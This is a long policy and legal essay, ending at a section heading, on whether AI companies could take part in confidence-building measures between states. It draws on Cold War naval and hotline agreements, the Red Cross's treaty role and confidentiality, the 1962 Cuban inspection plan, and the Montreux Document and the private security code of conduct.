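# Should AI companies be parties to confidence-building measures between states?

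## What confidence-building measures are and what it means to be a party

Confidence-building measures (CBMs) are steps rival states take to make their conduct more predictable to each other, such as setting up a hotline between capitals or giving advance notice of a military exercise. Governments sign them, but AI companies have the systems, the logs of what those systems did, and the staff who can explain the logs. Should those companies also sign CBMs, carry out duties under them, advise on them, or stay outside?

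The question became practical in September 2026, when the United States and China agreed on a direct line for warnings of serious AI incidents. It hardly came up during the Cold War, when CBMs took their present form. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) repeat Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's 2023 point that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies drive the development of AI.

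### Three Cold War examples

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war, and delays hampered their exchange of messages, according to HISTORY.com's *Hotline established between Washington and Moscow* (2009). Eight months later the two governments signed the hotline agreement, formally a *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), which set up a direct teleprinter link between their capitals for written messages. A cable circuit ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. Each government wrote in its own language. Each had to keep the link working on its own territory and deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader.

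According to an American commentary on the memorandum, Washington used the link during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967 to head off a misunderstanding of US fleet movements in the Mediterranean. Soviet observers could see the ships move but not the orders behind the movement, and a message could explain the reason before anyone in Moscow had to guess at it. Nobody can say whether Moscow would have guessed wrongly, and most claims that a CBM worked face the same difficulty.

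The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 concerns commanders rather than heads of government. In the late 1960s American and Soviet ships bumped one another, and ships and aircraft made threatening moves at close range. A captain who sees such a move has very little time to decide whether it is a bluff. The agreement banned some of the acts most open to misreading. As the Federation of American Scientists summarises the rules, neither navy may simulate attacks on the other's ships, launch objects towards them or light up their bridges. Surveillance ships keep a safe distance, and ships that manoeuvre near each other use accepted international signals. Each side gives notice, usually three to five days ahead, of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft. The two sides exchange information about incidents through the naval attachés in their capitals and meet every year to review how the agreement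 is working. In a protocol of 1973 they also promised not to simulate attacks on each other's nonmilitary ships, so shipowners gained some protection from an agreement to which they were not parties.

The naval historian David Winkler uses the US Navy's internal correspondence to describe a hard test of the annual review in 1980 (*We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, 2022). The Navy had sent a landing ship, the USS Harlan County, to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. Washington alleged six Soviet violations in eight days of April, and two more incidents followed. Soviet troops had entered Afghanistan four months before, and the head of the US Navy considered postponing the review due in Moscow in May. The delegation went after a legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, argued against postponement. Cifrino argued that Moscow could treat it as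 a breach and demand a new negotiation, and that the review existed so that each side could seek redress for violations.

Three years later, Navy Secretary John Lehman told reporters that when the Americans saw a pattern of Soviet harassment, they raised it at the next annual meeting "and those practices stopped." He added that the US side had changed the way its aircraft joined up on Soviet bombers after Soviet complaints. Lehman was praising his own service's work and gave no counts of incidents, but his account is more convincing than if he had reported only Soviet concessions.

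The delegates at those reviews came from the navies that ran the ships. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes the speed of the original negotiation, which took two sessions of nine days each, to naval staffs having a practical discussion away from political attention. A navy that received a complaint could also change its own procedures, whereas a foreign ministry that receives a complaint about a company's AI model can't change the company's procedures unless domestic law gives it that power. This is probably the best Cold War argument for including a technology's operators in the talks, though in 1972 the operators were part of the state.

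The hotline and the naval agreement predate the term "confidence-building measure". It entered diplomatic language after the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the closing document of a conference of 35 states, according to Puscas's *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). An army assembling for an exercise looks much like one assembling to invade, and the OSCE, the European security organisation that grew out of the conference, traces the Helsinki measures to the fear that large exercises could be used to launch a surprise attack.

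Under the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe's *The Helsinki Final Act* (1975), a state notifies all the others of any manoeuvre involving more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead, or as early as possible if it arranges the manoeuvre at shorter notice. The notice covers the purpose of the exercise, the states involved, the type and number of forces, the area and the expected dates. For a state whose territory extends beyond Europe, such as the Soviet Union, the promise covers only a zone within 250 kilometres of its European frontiers. Neighbours then have reason to stay calm when troops gather as announced, and to ask questions early when a large force gathers without notice. A US government paper in the Ford Library called the notices and the accompanying exchange of observers "modest but significant", and recorded that the smaller European countries had pressed for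 them.

### How CBMs differ from arms limits and verification

Unlike arms limits, which cap or ban weapons, these agreements did not remove any ships, missiles or soldiers. Verification means checking that the other side has kept to an arms limit, and it can require considerable technical ingenuity. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25. The two missiles looked identical from outside, so experts developed detectors that told them apart by their neutron signatures. The Helsinki measures included no such verification. States could invite foreign observers to an exercise, but the host decided how many came and on what conditions.

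The boundaries of CBMs are not exact. European states added verification, including on-site inspections, to their CBMs in the Stockholm Document of 1986, and added a yearly exchange of military information in the Vienna Document of 1990. The 1999 version also restricted how many exercises of more than 40,000 troops a state could hold in three calendar years. Puscas calls such provisions "constraint" measures and lists them alongside transparency measures (data exchanges, notices, visits) and cooperation measures (contact points, consultations, training). A cap on exercises still counts as a CBM because it restricts what an army does without limiting its arsenal.

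A company has reason to care whether it is joining a CBM, a verification regime or an arms limit. Under a CBM, an AI developer might only have to warn a government promptly and provide a contact who can be reached at night. Verification could require it to let outsiders examine its models or computing sites, and an arms limit could bar it from training a certain model at all. A developer might therefore willingly give warnings even if it would challenge inspections in court.

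### Political promises and binding agreements

Most CBMs are political promises rather than treaties. The states at Helsinki agreed that notice of manoeuvres "rests upon a voluntary basis". Presidents and prime ministers signed the Final Act in person, but the states declared it ineligible for registration under Article 102 of the UN Charter, the provision under which UN members register their treaties. Finland explained in its covering letter to the UN Secretary-General that registration would apply "were it a matter of a treaty or international agreement".

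The two older agreements appear to be binding. The US government published both the hotline agreement (State Department, *Direct communications link, memorandum of understanding*, 1963) and the naval agreement (State Department, *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas*, 1972) in its official series of treaties and other international acts, each with a date of entry into force. Publication in that series is strong evidence that they are binding, but not proof. The hotline memorandum's use of "shall" for what each government is to do also suggests a binding commitment, as does Cifrino's worry about a breach.

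A measure's legal force is a poor guide to whether states will comply with it. Puscas reports that, according to UNIDIR's experts, governments react sternly when a state abruptly drops a long-standing voluntary practice, so over time states are expected to comply with voluntary measures. The same experts point to a weaker record under the Biological Weapons Convention, where states are supposed to exchange forms about their laboratories and disease outbreaks. Governments have filed few forms, and filed them inconsistently. Some lack trained staff, but the experts saw unwillingness as the bigger problem.

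For companies, though, the legal form determines what they can join. A political text creates no legal duty, so signatories need no special legal capacity and the organisers can invite anyone. The states at Helsinki did not invite companies. They made many promises to help "organizations, enterprises and firms" in the chapters on trade, but they addressed the document on CBMs to states alone.

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) defines a treaty, for its own purposes, as a written agreement between states under international law, and a companion convention of 1986 covers treaties made by international organisations. Neither provides for companies as parties. Signature clauses also leave companies out. For example, the clause in i-law's *Convention on the High Seas, 1958* allows signature by states that belong to the United Nations or any of its specialised agencies, and by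 any other state that the General Assembly invites.

A binding agreement between a government and a foreign company is normally a contract rather than a treaty. The International Court of Justice considered such an agreement in 1952, after Iran had nationalised the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company. Britain argued that the company's 1933 concession from Iran was also a treaty between the two governments. The Court disagreed and treated it as a contract between a government and a foreign corporation. States write the rules of treaty-making, so they could open a particular treaty to companies if they all agreed. They can also take the much smaller step of giving a company rights under a treaty without making it a party.

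In treaty law, a "party" is a state or international organisation that has consented to be bound by a treaty. A wider definition is more useful for comparing what companies do. In this wider sense, a party is any actor that has accepted an agreement's commitments in its own name and answers to the other parties for keeping them. A company could be this kind of party to a political CBM if, for example, it promised several governments that it would report incidents and then attended a yearly review where any of them could complain about its record. A company that signs the same text only to show approval, and does not have to answer to the others for its record, is not a party.

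### When a state answers for a company

A company's conduct can put its government in breach of an agreement even if the company is not a party to it. The International Law Commission (2001), the UN's body of legal experts, set out the general rules in a set of articles titled *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*. The UN General Assembly took note of the articles in December 2001, but they are not a treaty.

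Under article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when an act or omission attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. If a CBM is only a political promise, it creates no such obligation. Breaking it may damage a government's reputation or bring retaliation, but does not by itself make the state responsible under international law.

As to attribution, a company's act does not become the state's act merely because the company is registered there. The International Law Commission explains in its commentary that international law could in theory attribute to a state everything its nationals and corporations do. The law avoids this, partly to respect the autonomy of people who act on their own account. There are three main routes by which a private company's conduct does count as the state's:

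- The state's law empowers the company to exercise some governmental authority, and the company acts in that capacity (article 5). A statute that made an AI developer the official sender of incident warnings to a foreign government might do this. The state would then answer for a false warning even if the company had ignored its instructions (article 7).
- The company in fact acts on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control (article 8). If officials told a developer to deny an incident, the denial would be the state's own. Ordinary regulation is a long way from this.
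- The state acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own (article 11).

Outside these routes, a state can still answer for its own failure to prevent harm. The Commission's example is the Tellini case of 1923, in which assassins on Greek territory killed the chairman and several members of an international commission marking out the Greek–Albanian border. A panel of jurists advised the League of Nations that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it "has neglected to take all reasonable measures" to prevent it and to pursue and try the criminal. Because the killing was not Greece's act, Greece's responsibility depended on how diligent its authorities had been before and after it. Where a state has a duty to prevent an event, the breach occurs when the event does (article 14), so careless oversight does not breach that duty if the event never happens.

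Two states might bind themselves by treaty to warn each other of serious AI incidents, and a frontier developer (a company training models at or near the highest level of capability) might then hide one from its own government. The concealment is the company's act, so whether the government has broken the treaty depends on what it promised. If it promised only to pass on the incidents it knows about, it has not broken the treaty. If it promised to warn of every serious incident on its territory, it has, even if domestic law gave it no power to make the company talk, because international law alone decides whether a state's conduct is wrongful (article 3). If it promised to take reasonable measures to find out about incidents, the argument would resemble the one about Greece, and would concern whether the government required companies to report and checked whether they did.

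Negotiators can choose among these wordings, and can write special rules that displace the general ones (article 55). The articles offer no claim against the company, because the Commission limited them to states and, in its *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with comments*, expressly excluded the responsibility of non-state entities. The government that received no warning would have to seek a remedy from the other government, or from the developer if domestic law or a contract allowed it.

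### Five forms of participation

A company can take part in a CBM in five ways, which differ mostly in who can call it to account.

| Form | What the company or body does | Who can call it to account | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | Accepts the commitments in its own name | The other parties | A developer promises several governments incident reports and answers their complaints at a yearly review |
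| Supporter | Publicly endorses a text without owing legal duties to the states that endorse it | The public and the other endorsers, informally | A software company adds its name to a declaration on security in cyberspace |
| Implementer | Carries out a measure because its own government requires it to | Its own government, which alone is a party | A chemical plant reports its production so that its government can declare it to other states |
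| Intermediary | Carries messages, inspects or verifies, from outside the dispute | Both sides, which can withdraw their consent | The Red Cross visits prisoners of war held by each side |
| Adviser | Informs a delegation or working group, without deciding or signing | The delegation that asked for advice | An AI company's engineer explains to negotiators what a model's logs can show |

One company can hold several of these roles. An engineer who advises a delegation may work for a firm that later has to implement the result, so the firm has an interest in keeping its obligations light.

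Some arrangements do not fit neatly into any of the five. Under the hotline memorandum, Moscow paid to lease the telegraph circuits from Moscow to Helsinki, Washington paid for those from Washington to London, and the two governments split the cost of the rest of the cable route equally. The memorandum does not mention the owners of those circuits, whether private carriers or state telegraph offices. They kept a nuclear hotline running as suppliers under a lease. Their position was close to the implementer's, but they worked for a fee and not under a legal order.

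Puscas recounts that when states' talks on CBMs for outer space stalled, commercial space operators with investments to protect began to define their own best practices, which she calls "unofficial CBMs". These are not CBMs in the strict sense, because no state promised anything, though a practice that operators follow consistently can make events in orbit easier to interpret. Governments seem to expect companies to play some part in CBMs for AI. At a UNIDIR workshop in May 2024, where delegates from every UN regional group discussed possible CBMs for AI, one view was that the technology's mix of civilian and military uses called for several forms of interaction, "including with industry", which could mean anything from signing a measure to taking part in a briefing.

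## The Red Cross: a private body with tasks written into treaties

Only states can join the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect the wounded, prisoners and civilians in war. But the Conventions also assign tasks to a private body, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), and name it in dozens of articles. The ICRC helps carry out the treaties as an intermediary, not as a party.

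Private individuals founded the ICRC in 1863. Under its *Statutes of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2025), it is still an association governed by the Swiss Civil Code, the same legal form that Swiss sports clubs use. It has 15 to 25 members, all Swiss citizens, who choose new members themselves. Apart from the president and vice-president, they serve as volunteers. The ICRC has no shareholders, and if it closed, its assets would go to other humanitarian organisations, not to donors or members.

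In *Tools to do the job*, ICRC legal adviser Debuf (2016) describes the organization as a hybrid. States gave it functions by treaty, but they did not found it and have no seats on its governing body. Debuf adds that states have never suggested taking it over. Because private citizens of one neutral country control the ICRC, it can more easily be neutral and look neutral.

### Its tasks under the Geneva Conventions

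The main supervisors under the Conventions are "protecting powers", neutral states that look after one side's interests in the other side's territory. The ICRC works alongside them and can stand in for them.

| Task | Articles | What the state can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Visit prisoners of war anywhere and interview them without witnesses | Third Convention, article 126 | Individual delegates, whom it must approve; visits themselves only for "imperative military necessity", and only temporarily |
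| Visit places where civilians are interned, detained or at work | Fourth Convention, article 143 | Visits, under the same narrow exception |
| Offer humanitarian help in a war between states | First to Third Conventions, article 9; Fourth, article 10 | The whole offer, since the work needs the consent of the parties to the conflict |
| Offer its services in a civil war | Article 3 of all four Conventions | The whole offer, since the article contains no duty to accept |
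| Take over a protecting power's humanitarian functions | First to Third Conventions, article 10; Fourth, article 11 | Very little: if nobody else fills the role, the state "shall request or shall accept" such an offer |

The right to visit prisoners of war is much stronger than the right to offer help. A government that holds enemy soldiers can object to a particular delegate, but it can't lawfully keep delegates out for long. According to the *Commentary on the Third Geneva Convention* (2021), which the ICRC prepared, access to people detained in a war between states is now also a rule of customary law, the law that grows out of the consistent practice of states.

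One further task comes close to a CBM. Under articles 122 and 123 of the *Geneva Convention Relative to the Treatment of Prisoners of War* (1949), each side collects the names, ranks and service numbers of the prisoners it holds, and news of transfers, escapes and deaths. It also collects reports on the seriously ill, weekly if possible, and sends all this to the other side through the protecting power and a central agency that the ICRC runs in a neutral country. The Convention fixes in advance which facts each side must send, so nobody has to decide during a war whether a prisoner's name is a military secret.

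### Confidentiality and the Simić decision

A commander who opens a prison camp to outsiders has to trust them to be discreet about what they see. ICRC delegates report their findings to the authorities holding the prisoners and do not share those findings with the enemy, the press or the courts. Every ICRC employment contract includes a pledge of discretion.

The Simić case tested that practice in court. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, or ICTY (1999), had to decide whether prosecutors could call a former ICRC interpreter as a witness. The interpreter had accompanied delegates on visits to places of detention in Bosnia and to a prisoner exchange. He had volunteered to testify, and the prosecutors considered his evidence important for proving the guilt of some of the accused. The ICRC objected that what he knew belonged to the organisation, because he had learned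 it while working for it.

The judges ruled that he could not give the evidence. They reasoned that states had given the ICRC its tasks in the Conventions and must therefore have given it the means to carry them out. Those means included confidentiality, because the ICRC's access to prisoners depends on being trusted to keep what it learns private. The 188 states that had ratified the Conventions had thus accepted a duty to keep ICRC information out of court. The judges found the same rule in customary law, which bound the tribunal itself. Since the rule had no exceptions, they did not weigh the ICRC's interest against the value of the evidence, or consider whether hiding the witness's identity would be enough.

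The ICRC's prediction that it would lose access if its staff testified was plausible, but the evidence for it was thin. General Sir Rupert Smith said the ICRC had agreed with the Bosnian Serbs in 1995 to evacuate civilians from the enclave of Zepa. He thought the Serbs agreed because they saw the ICRC as independent, and that most of those civilians would probably have died otherwise. But the ICRC conceded that nobody could fully verify the prediction, because its staff did not give evidence in court. The nearest thing to a counterexample was in 1946, when it let three delegates send written answers to the Nuremberg tribunal.

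In a separate opinion in the ICTY (1999) case, Judge David Hunt accepted that testimony would seriously endanger access but rejected an absolute rule against it. He asked what should happen if an ICRC employee's evidence were vital to proving an accused person innocent. Under the majority's rule, that person's liberty would depend on the discretion of "the very body whose interests are at stake". Hunt wanted international criminal courts to weigh the risk to access against the need for the evidence in each case. His objection is strong as a matter of justice, but the promise of a later balancing by judges would do little to reassure a camp commander deciding whether to admit a delegate.

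The ICRC's silence, above all during the Second World War, has also drawn criticism outside the courtroom. In October 1942 its members knew that Germany was deporting Jews. They discussed a public appeal about the treatment of civilians and decided against it. The ICRC has since acknowledged this as a failure. It told the ICTY that it now speaks publicly about major and repeated violations, in general terms, when it hopes to stop them and is confident that speaking will not harm its work. The last condition is hard to meet when the government responsible for the violations also decides whether the ICRC can visit prisoners.

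Staying silent does not guarantee the ICRC entry either. Hunt observed that, whatever the Conventions provide, the ICRC gets in only if the warring parties are willing to admit it. It cannot force a government to open a camp, and if it protests loudly, it may lose access to other camps in the same country.

### Immunities and a seat at the UN

States have also protected the ICRC's independence in their own laws. By April 2015 the ICRC had signed status agreements with 95 states, and another eight had extended domestic legislation to cover it, according to Debuf. These arrangements usually exempt it from taxes and customs duties and allow it to run its own radio network. Several of the agreements also bar courts from calling its staff as witnesses, and Croatia's agreement keeps staff immune for their official acts even after they leave.

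The agreement with Switzerland goes further by guaranteeing the ICRC's freedom of action and providing that Switzerland bears no international responsibility for what the ICRC does on Swiss territory. A state that wanted a private body to carry messages between rivals could use a similar clause to separate itself from that body's conduct. The clause would be less convincing if the state also gave the body instructions.

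In October 1990 the UN General Assembly made the ICRC an observer, which allows it to attend the Assembly's sessions and take part in its work. More than 130 states sponsored the resolution, and it passed by consensus. Italy, introducing it, insisted that it set no precedent for other non-governmental organisations, and India and the United States made the same point. By the time Debuf was writing, only three other non-intergovernmental bodies, none of them a company, had gained this status: the international federation of Red Cross societies, the Inter-Parliamentary Union and the International Olympic Committee. States made an exception for a private body with treaty tasks, but tried to keep it narrow.

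### The plan to inspect ships bound for Cuba

The missile crisis that led to the Washington–Moscow hotline also produced a plan for ICRC inspectors to search Soviet ships. *The ICRC and the 1962 Cuban missile crisis* (Fischer, 2001) uses American, Soviet, UN and Swiss archives to show that the proposal came from the UN Secretary-General, U Thant. Many people at the time believed that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had asked for the Red Cross so that the searches would look humanitarian.

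The ICRC's president, Léopold Boissier, probably gave U Thant the idea of involving the Committee. On the evening of 25 October 1962, an ICRC official took an informal message from Boissier to the UN office in Geneva, offering U Thant any help the Committee could give. The message reached New York on 26 October. That day U Thant suggested to the Soviet delegate that officials from neutral countries, or the ICRC, might check that ships arriving in Cuba carried no weapons while the United States suspended its naval blockade. The timing is Fischer's main evidence for Boissier's influence.

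On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. The next day Moscow accepted Red Cross inspectors on its ships, and Washington accepted them on condition that they were all Swiss. *Cable from Swiss observer at the United Nations (Thalmann)* (1962) reports that the Americans agreed right away.

Boissier agreed in principle that same afternoon, but only if all three governments, including Cuba's, made a formal request. That condition was awkward because Khrushchev had settled with President Kennedy without telling Fidel Castro. Castro was furious and refused both UN inspection of the missile sites and Red Cross inspection in Cuban ports. He said Moscow could decide for itself whether to let inspectors board its ships on the high seas.

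Some members of the Committee wanted to turn down the request for about 30 inspectors. The majority sent Paul Rüegger, a former ICRC president, to New York to negotiate. On 6 November he proposed that the ICRC recruit the inspectors and station them on neutral ships, while the UN would instruct and supervise them. The ICRC would not take direct responsibility for the inspections. If the teams couldn't do their work, they would report this to the UN. The American delegates liked the procedure and brought a list of Swedish ships for charter. The Cuban ambassador did not object to searches outside Cuban waters.

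The Soviet delegate saw little point in the plan. He considered the blockade illegal and expected the missiles to be gone by 10 November, after which he saw no reason for inspections to replace it. Rüegger needed "a good week" to get his inspectors working, so on that schedule the missiles would be gone before inspections began.

Meanwhile, the superpowers had found a way to check the withdrawal themselves. Soviet crews carried the departing missiles on deck with the covers off, and American ships came alongside to photograph and count them. The first inspection took place on 7 November, while Rüegger was still in talks. American aircraft kept watching the island, with Moscow's tacit consent. Rüegger flew home on 10 November. Ten days later, Swiss officials were still writing to each other about how to find politically unobjectionable inspectors, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's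 *Involvement of the ICRC in the Cuban inspection* (1962).

The episode is good evidence that two nuclear powers can quickly agree on a private body as inspector, but it doesn't show how well such a body would inspect, since nobody from the ICRC ever boarded a ship. In the *Annual Report of the International Committee*, the ICRC treated the request as proof of confidence in it, while conceding that the mission lay outside its traditional work. Both governments accepted the ICRC for the reputation for neutrality it had earned elsewhere. It had no team ready to search cargo ships, and the crisis moved too fast for it to assemble one.

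Critics in Switzerland thought the ICRC should never have agreed. Willy Bretscher, a member of parliament, argued in the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* that such a political task could compromise the neutrality that the ICRC's humanitarian work depended on, and that neutral states should do the inspecting. The president of the French Red Cross wanted the ICRC to go further and monitor a future ban on nuclear tests under a fifth Geneva Convention.

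Fischer reports that the ICRC decided to offer such help again only if nuclear war threatened, the UN declared itself unable to act, the mission could be effective and fitted Red Cross principles, and every party accepted the ICRC's terms. Strictly applied, the condition about the UN would have ruled out the Cuban mission, which the UN itself had requested and was to supervise.

### Could an AI company play the same part?

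ICRC delegates inspect prisons run by others, whereas an AI developer that reported an incident would usually be reporting on its own system. The developer's position would then be closer to that of the government holding the prisoners than to that of the delegate.

Another difference is that developers have a financial stake in what they report. ICRC members gain nothing from a harsh or a lenient report about a camp. A developer might lose customers by admitting that its model had caused serious harm, and win some if a foreign competitor had to make the same admission. A government would have to allow for both motives when judging a developer's warning, or the lack of one.

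Nationality also makes companies less suitable. In 1962 Washington wanted only Swiss inspectors, whereas the best-known frontier developers are American or Chinese. Each therefore comes from one of the two countries that agreed on the 2026 incident channel. A developer from a third country would look more neutral but would still be a competitor.

Government funding does not necessarily make a private body unacceptable to rival states. States party to the Geneva Conventions provide about 80% of the ICRC's budget, according to Debuf, and it remains acceptable to governments at war with its donors. But these contributions are voluntary, and the ICRC sells its donors nothing. A developer that supplies models to its own country's armed forces has a commercial reason to please them, and a rival state could reasonably treat it as part of the opposing military effort.

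Secrecy is probably the hardest condition to meet. Suppose that, after an incident, China let an American developer examine the logs of a Chinese model. Beijing would have to trust the developer to keep what it learned from the US government, from American courts and from its own engineers, who might be building a competing model. The ICRC has refused to testify for decades and has legal protection in about a hundred countries. A developer has to obey lawful orders from its own government unless the law exempts it. The United States did add the ICRC to its law on international organisations in 1988, but it justified this by the ICRC's place in the Geneva Conventions. For several years before that, the State Department had refused to treat the ICRC as an international organisation.

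A developer could more easily copy the arrangement for lists of prisoners. Two states could agree in advance on a few facts to exchange after an AI incident, such as when it began, what kind of system was involved and whether it was still running. The developer would give those facts to its own government and keep the rest confidential. It would then be an implementer, and someone else, perhaps an independent AI evaluator, would be the intermediary. There may be more demand for such a body than in 1962, when the US Navy could count missiles on a deck from a passing ship, because outsiders cannot read a model's logs unless somebody hands them over.

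## Private military companies: one text for states and another for firms

In 2006 the ICRC and the Swiss government began talks about companies that supply armed guards and other military services in war zones. The talks produced a document for states in 2008, and a separate code for companies followed in 2010. Both texts aim to protect civilians and uphold the law of war, so neither is a CBM. Still, states and firms accepted matching duties without signing the same text. Rival states could use the same design for AI.

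### The killings at Nisour Square

In September 2007 guards from Blackwater, an American company that protected US diplomats, opened fire on civilians in Nisour Square, Baghdad. UN News (2020) reported 14 dead and at least 17 wounded, though some accounts say 17 died.

Iraq could not put the guards on trial. The American-led occupation authority had issued Order 17 in 2004. According to Inkstick, the order exempted contractors from Iraqi legal proceedings and left them to the courts of their home country. American courts could try contractors who worked for the military, but it was doubtful whether they could try those who worked for the State Department. Hurst (2012) recounts that Patrick Kennedy, who led the department's review after the shooting, had to ask how such guards could ultimately be disciplined.

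American courts eventually convicted four of the guards, one of murder and three of manslaughter. President Trump pardoned all four in December 2020. A UN working group on mercenaries said the pardons violated American obligations under international law (UN Geneva, 2020).

Whether the United States itself was responsible for the deaths was a separate question. The Congressional Research Service's *Private Security Contractors in Iraq and Afghanistan* said only that contractors' conduct "may be attributable to the United States". Under the International Law Commission's articles, that would depend on whether American law had given the guards governmental authority, or whether officials had in fact directed their actions in the square.

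### The Montreux Document

Seventeen governments, including those of the United States, China, Iraq and Afghanistan, adopted the Montreux Document by consensus in September 2008 after consulting security companies and civil society groups. But companies and non-governmental organisations cannot join because the main aim was to remind states of their own responsibility, as the ICRC explains in *The Montreux Document* (2009). The document now has the support of 61 states and three international organisations, according to *The Montreux Document* from the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA).

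The document sorts states by their relation to a company:

- A contracting state hires the company.
- A territorial state has the company working on its soil.
- A home state is where the company is registered, or where its management sits if that is a different country.

At Nisour Square, the United States was both the contracting and the home state, and Iraq was the territorial state. All three kinds of state must do what they can to make companies respect the law of war. They must also investigate serious crimes by company staff and prosecute them where international law requires it. Contracting states have further duties. For example, they may not hire a company for work that the law of war reserves for state officials, such as commanding a prisoner-of-war camp.

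The Montreux Document restated existing law and created no new obligations. On attribution, it largely repeated the International Law Commission's rules and noted that signing a contract with a company does not in itself make a state responsible for what the company does, so the doubt about Nisour Square remained. The ICRC and the governments did put beyond dispute that a state keeps its own duties under international law when it hires a company.

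The second half of the document lists non-binding good practices, many of them about purchasing. A contracting state should look into a company's past conduct and consider using criteria other than price alone. Its contracts can require the company to report any use of firearms immediately, and can let officials remove individual guards. It can respond to misconduct by fining the company, ending the contract or barring the company from future ones. When it negotiates contractors' legal status with a territorial state, it should also consider which courts could try them, a gap that Order 17 had left.

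### The code for companies

The companies' own text, the *International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers*, dates from November 2010. The International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA) oversees it. In the current version (ICoCA, 2021), companies endorse the principles of the Montreux Document as these apply to private security companies, and promise to follow the Code even when a client's contract does not mention it. Like the Helsinki Final Act, the Code creates no new legal obligations.

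Many of its commitments have a counterpart in the Montreux Document:

| Subject | What a contracting state should do | What a company promises |
|---|---|---|
| Firearms | Require the company to follow rules on force, such as firing only when necessary in defence of oneself or others | Staff fire at people only in self-defence, to defend others from imminent death or serious injury, or to stop a crime that gravely threatens life |
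| Serious crimes | Investigate, and prosecute or hand over suspects where international law requires it | Report reasonable suspicions to the client and to a competent authority |
| Subcontractors | Make the main contractor show that they meet equivalent requirements | Require them to follow the Code |
| Complaints | Consider whether the company has a way for people it harms to complain | Run a fair and accessible grievance procedure |

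Signing the Code was easy at first. The companies had committed to setting up independent oversight within 18 months, but the association did not exist until September 2013, almost three years after the Code. In 2021 the association replaced the term "signatory companies" with "members" and "affiliates" (ICoCA, *Revisions to the Code*, 2021). Both have to accept monitoring, so a company no longer gains any standing just by signing.

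Like the ICRC, the association is a non-profit body under Swiss law. Governments, companies and civil society groups each hold four of the twelve seats on its board. Under ICoCA's *Articles of Association*, most board decisions need eight votes, including at least two from each group. Three of the four industry directors could therefore block a decision against another company, unless conflict-of-interest rules kept them from voting. The industry group can also delay decisions by not attending. According to the minutes of ICoCA's *Q1* (2026) board meeting, too few industry directors attended for the board to adopt any resolutions.

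In CBM terms, a member company comes close to being a party, because it is accountable for its commitments to a board that includes governments. But it is a party only to the Code and has no obligations to the states that support the Montreux Document.

### Certification, monitoring and complaints

A company that wants certification first hires an outside auditor. The auditor checks the company's management against one of three recognised standards, two for security operations generally and one for armed guards on ships, according to ICoCA's *Certification* page. The association then makes its own assessment. Under the original articles, a certificate lasts three years. Companies that are not ready for certification can join as transitional members, which must get certified by a deadline, or as affiliates, which have no deadline and no vote.

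The association monitors companies mostly through their annual written self-assessments, public sources and reports from its civil society members. If staff find an alleged violation, the director refers it to the board, which can set a deadline for corrective action and begin suspension proceedings if the company misses it.

Staff can also inspect a site. They carried out their first field-based review in December 2024, eleven years after the association began, at Barrick's North Mara gold mine in Tanzania. UN experts had written a letter alleging human rights violations there. According to ICoCA's *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025), the reviewers interviewed guards, mine managers, police and local people, and found no credible evidence against the certified security company. They did not investigate the public police, who were outside their remit. The association gave its detailed report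 to the security company and Barrick.

Anyone harmed by a member company can complain, as can anyone who has reason to believe that a violation has occurred or is about to. The staff usually point the person to the company's own grievance procedure. If the person says that procedure is unfair or inaccessible, the staff review it, and the board can recommend changes or offer mediation. The board cannot order the company to pay compensation, but as a final sanction it can suspend or expel the company.

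ICoCA has rarely expelled anyone. ICoCA (2023) reported five terminations of membership or affiliate status in 2022, one of them for failing to cooperate in good faith. There were none in 2023, according to ICoCA, and one in 2025. By the end of 2025 it had received 57 complaints in total, 23 of them against member companies. That is very few for an industry that puts armed people in war zones. The number may be low because companies behave well, or because people such as villagers near a guarded mine have trouble finding out that an office in Geneva takes complaints.

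### Purchasing rules

The strongest reason for a company to join is that clients require it. The U.S. Department of State's *Worldwide Protective Services III (WPS III)* (2020) invited bids for armed protection contracts worth up to $15 billion in total. Winning companies had 60 days to produce a letter from the association confirming they were members in good standing, and could not start work without it. Subcontractors that provided security had to be members too.

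Switzerland went further and wrote the requirement into law. Article 7 of the *Federal Act of 27 September 2013 on Private Security Services provided Abroad* (droit-bilingue.ch's copy) requires the companies it covers to sign the 2010 Code, whoever their clients are. The Swiss FDFA's *Federal Act on Private Security Services Provided Abroad (PSSA)* adds that companies must declare planned work in advance and may not take a direct part in hostilities. In ICoCA's *The United Kingdom* (2024), the British government says only that it encourages membership "where necessary".

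These rules seem to have helped the association recruit members. *A step too far* (Defence in Depth, 2022) reports that it had 66 member companies in December 2021, down from a peak of 115, and 32 affiliates. By April 2026 it had 189 companies of all kinds. According to ICoCA, its staff told the board that tender requirements had largely driven the growth and that demand for certification was rising in Iraq and Somalia. Private clients also contribute. For instance, every security company on the East African crude oil pipeline has to be a member.

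About half of the increase up to October 2025 came from affiliates, which can stay uncertified indefinitely. That month ICoCA had 85 certified members, 22 transitional members and 70 affiliates, so full membership was still slightly below its old peak.

It is less clear that the rules keep non-members out. According to a student's case study published by ICoCA, DynCorp and three other companies lost their State Department work because they had not joined. But according to the same study, several other companies won contracts first and joined later. That supports the idea that contracts push companies to join, but somewhat undermines the study's explanation for DynCorp's loss. None of this evidence compares how members' and non-members' guards behave toward civilians.

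### The firms and states outside

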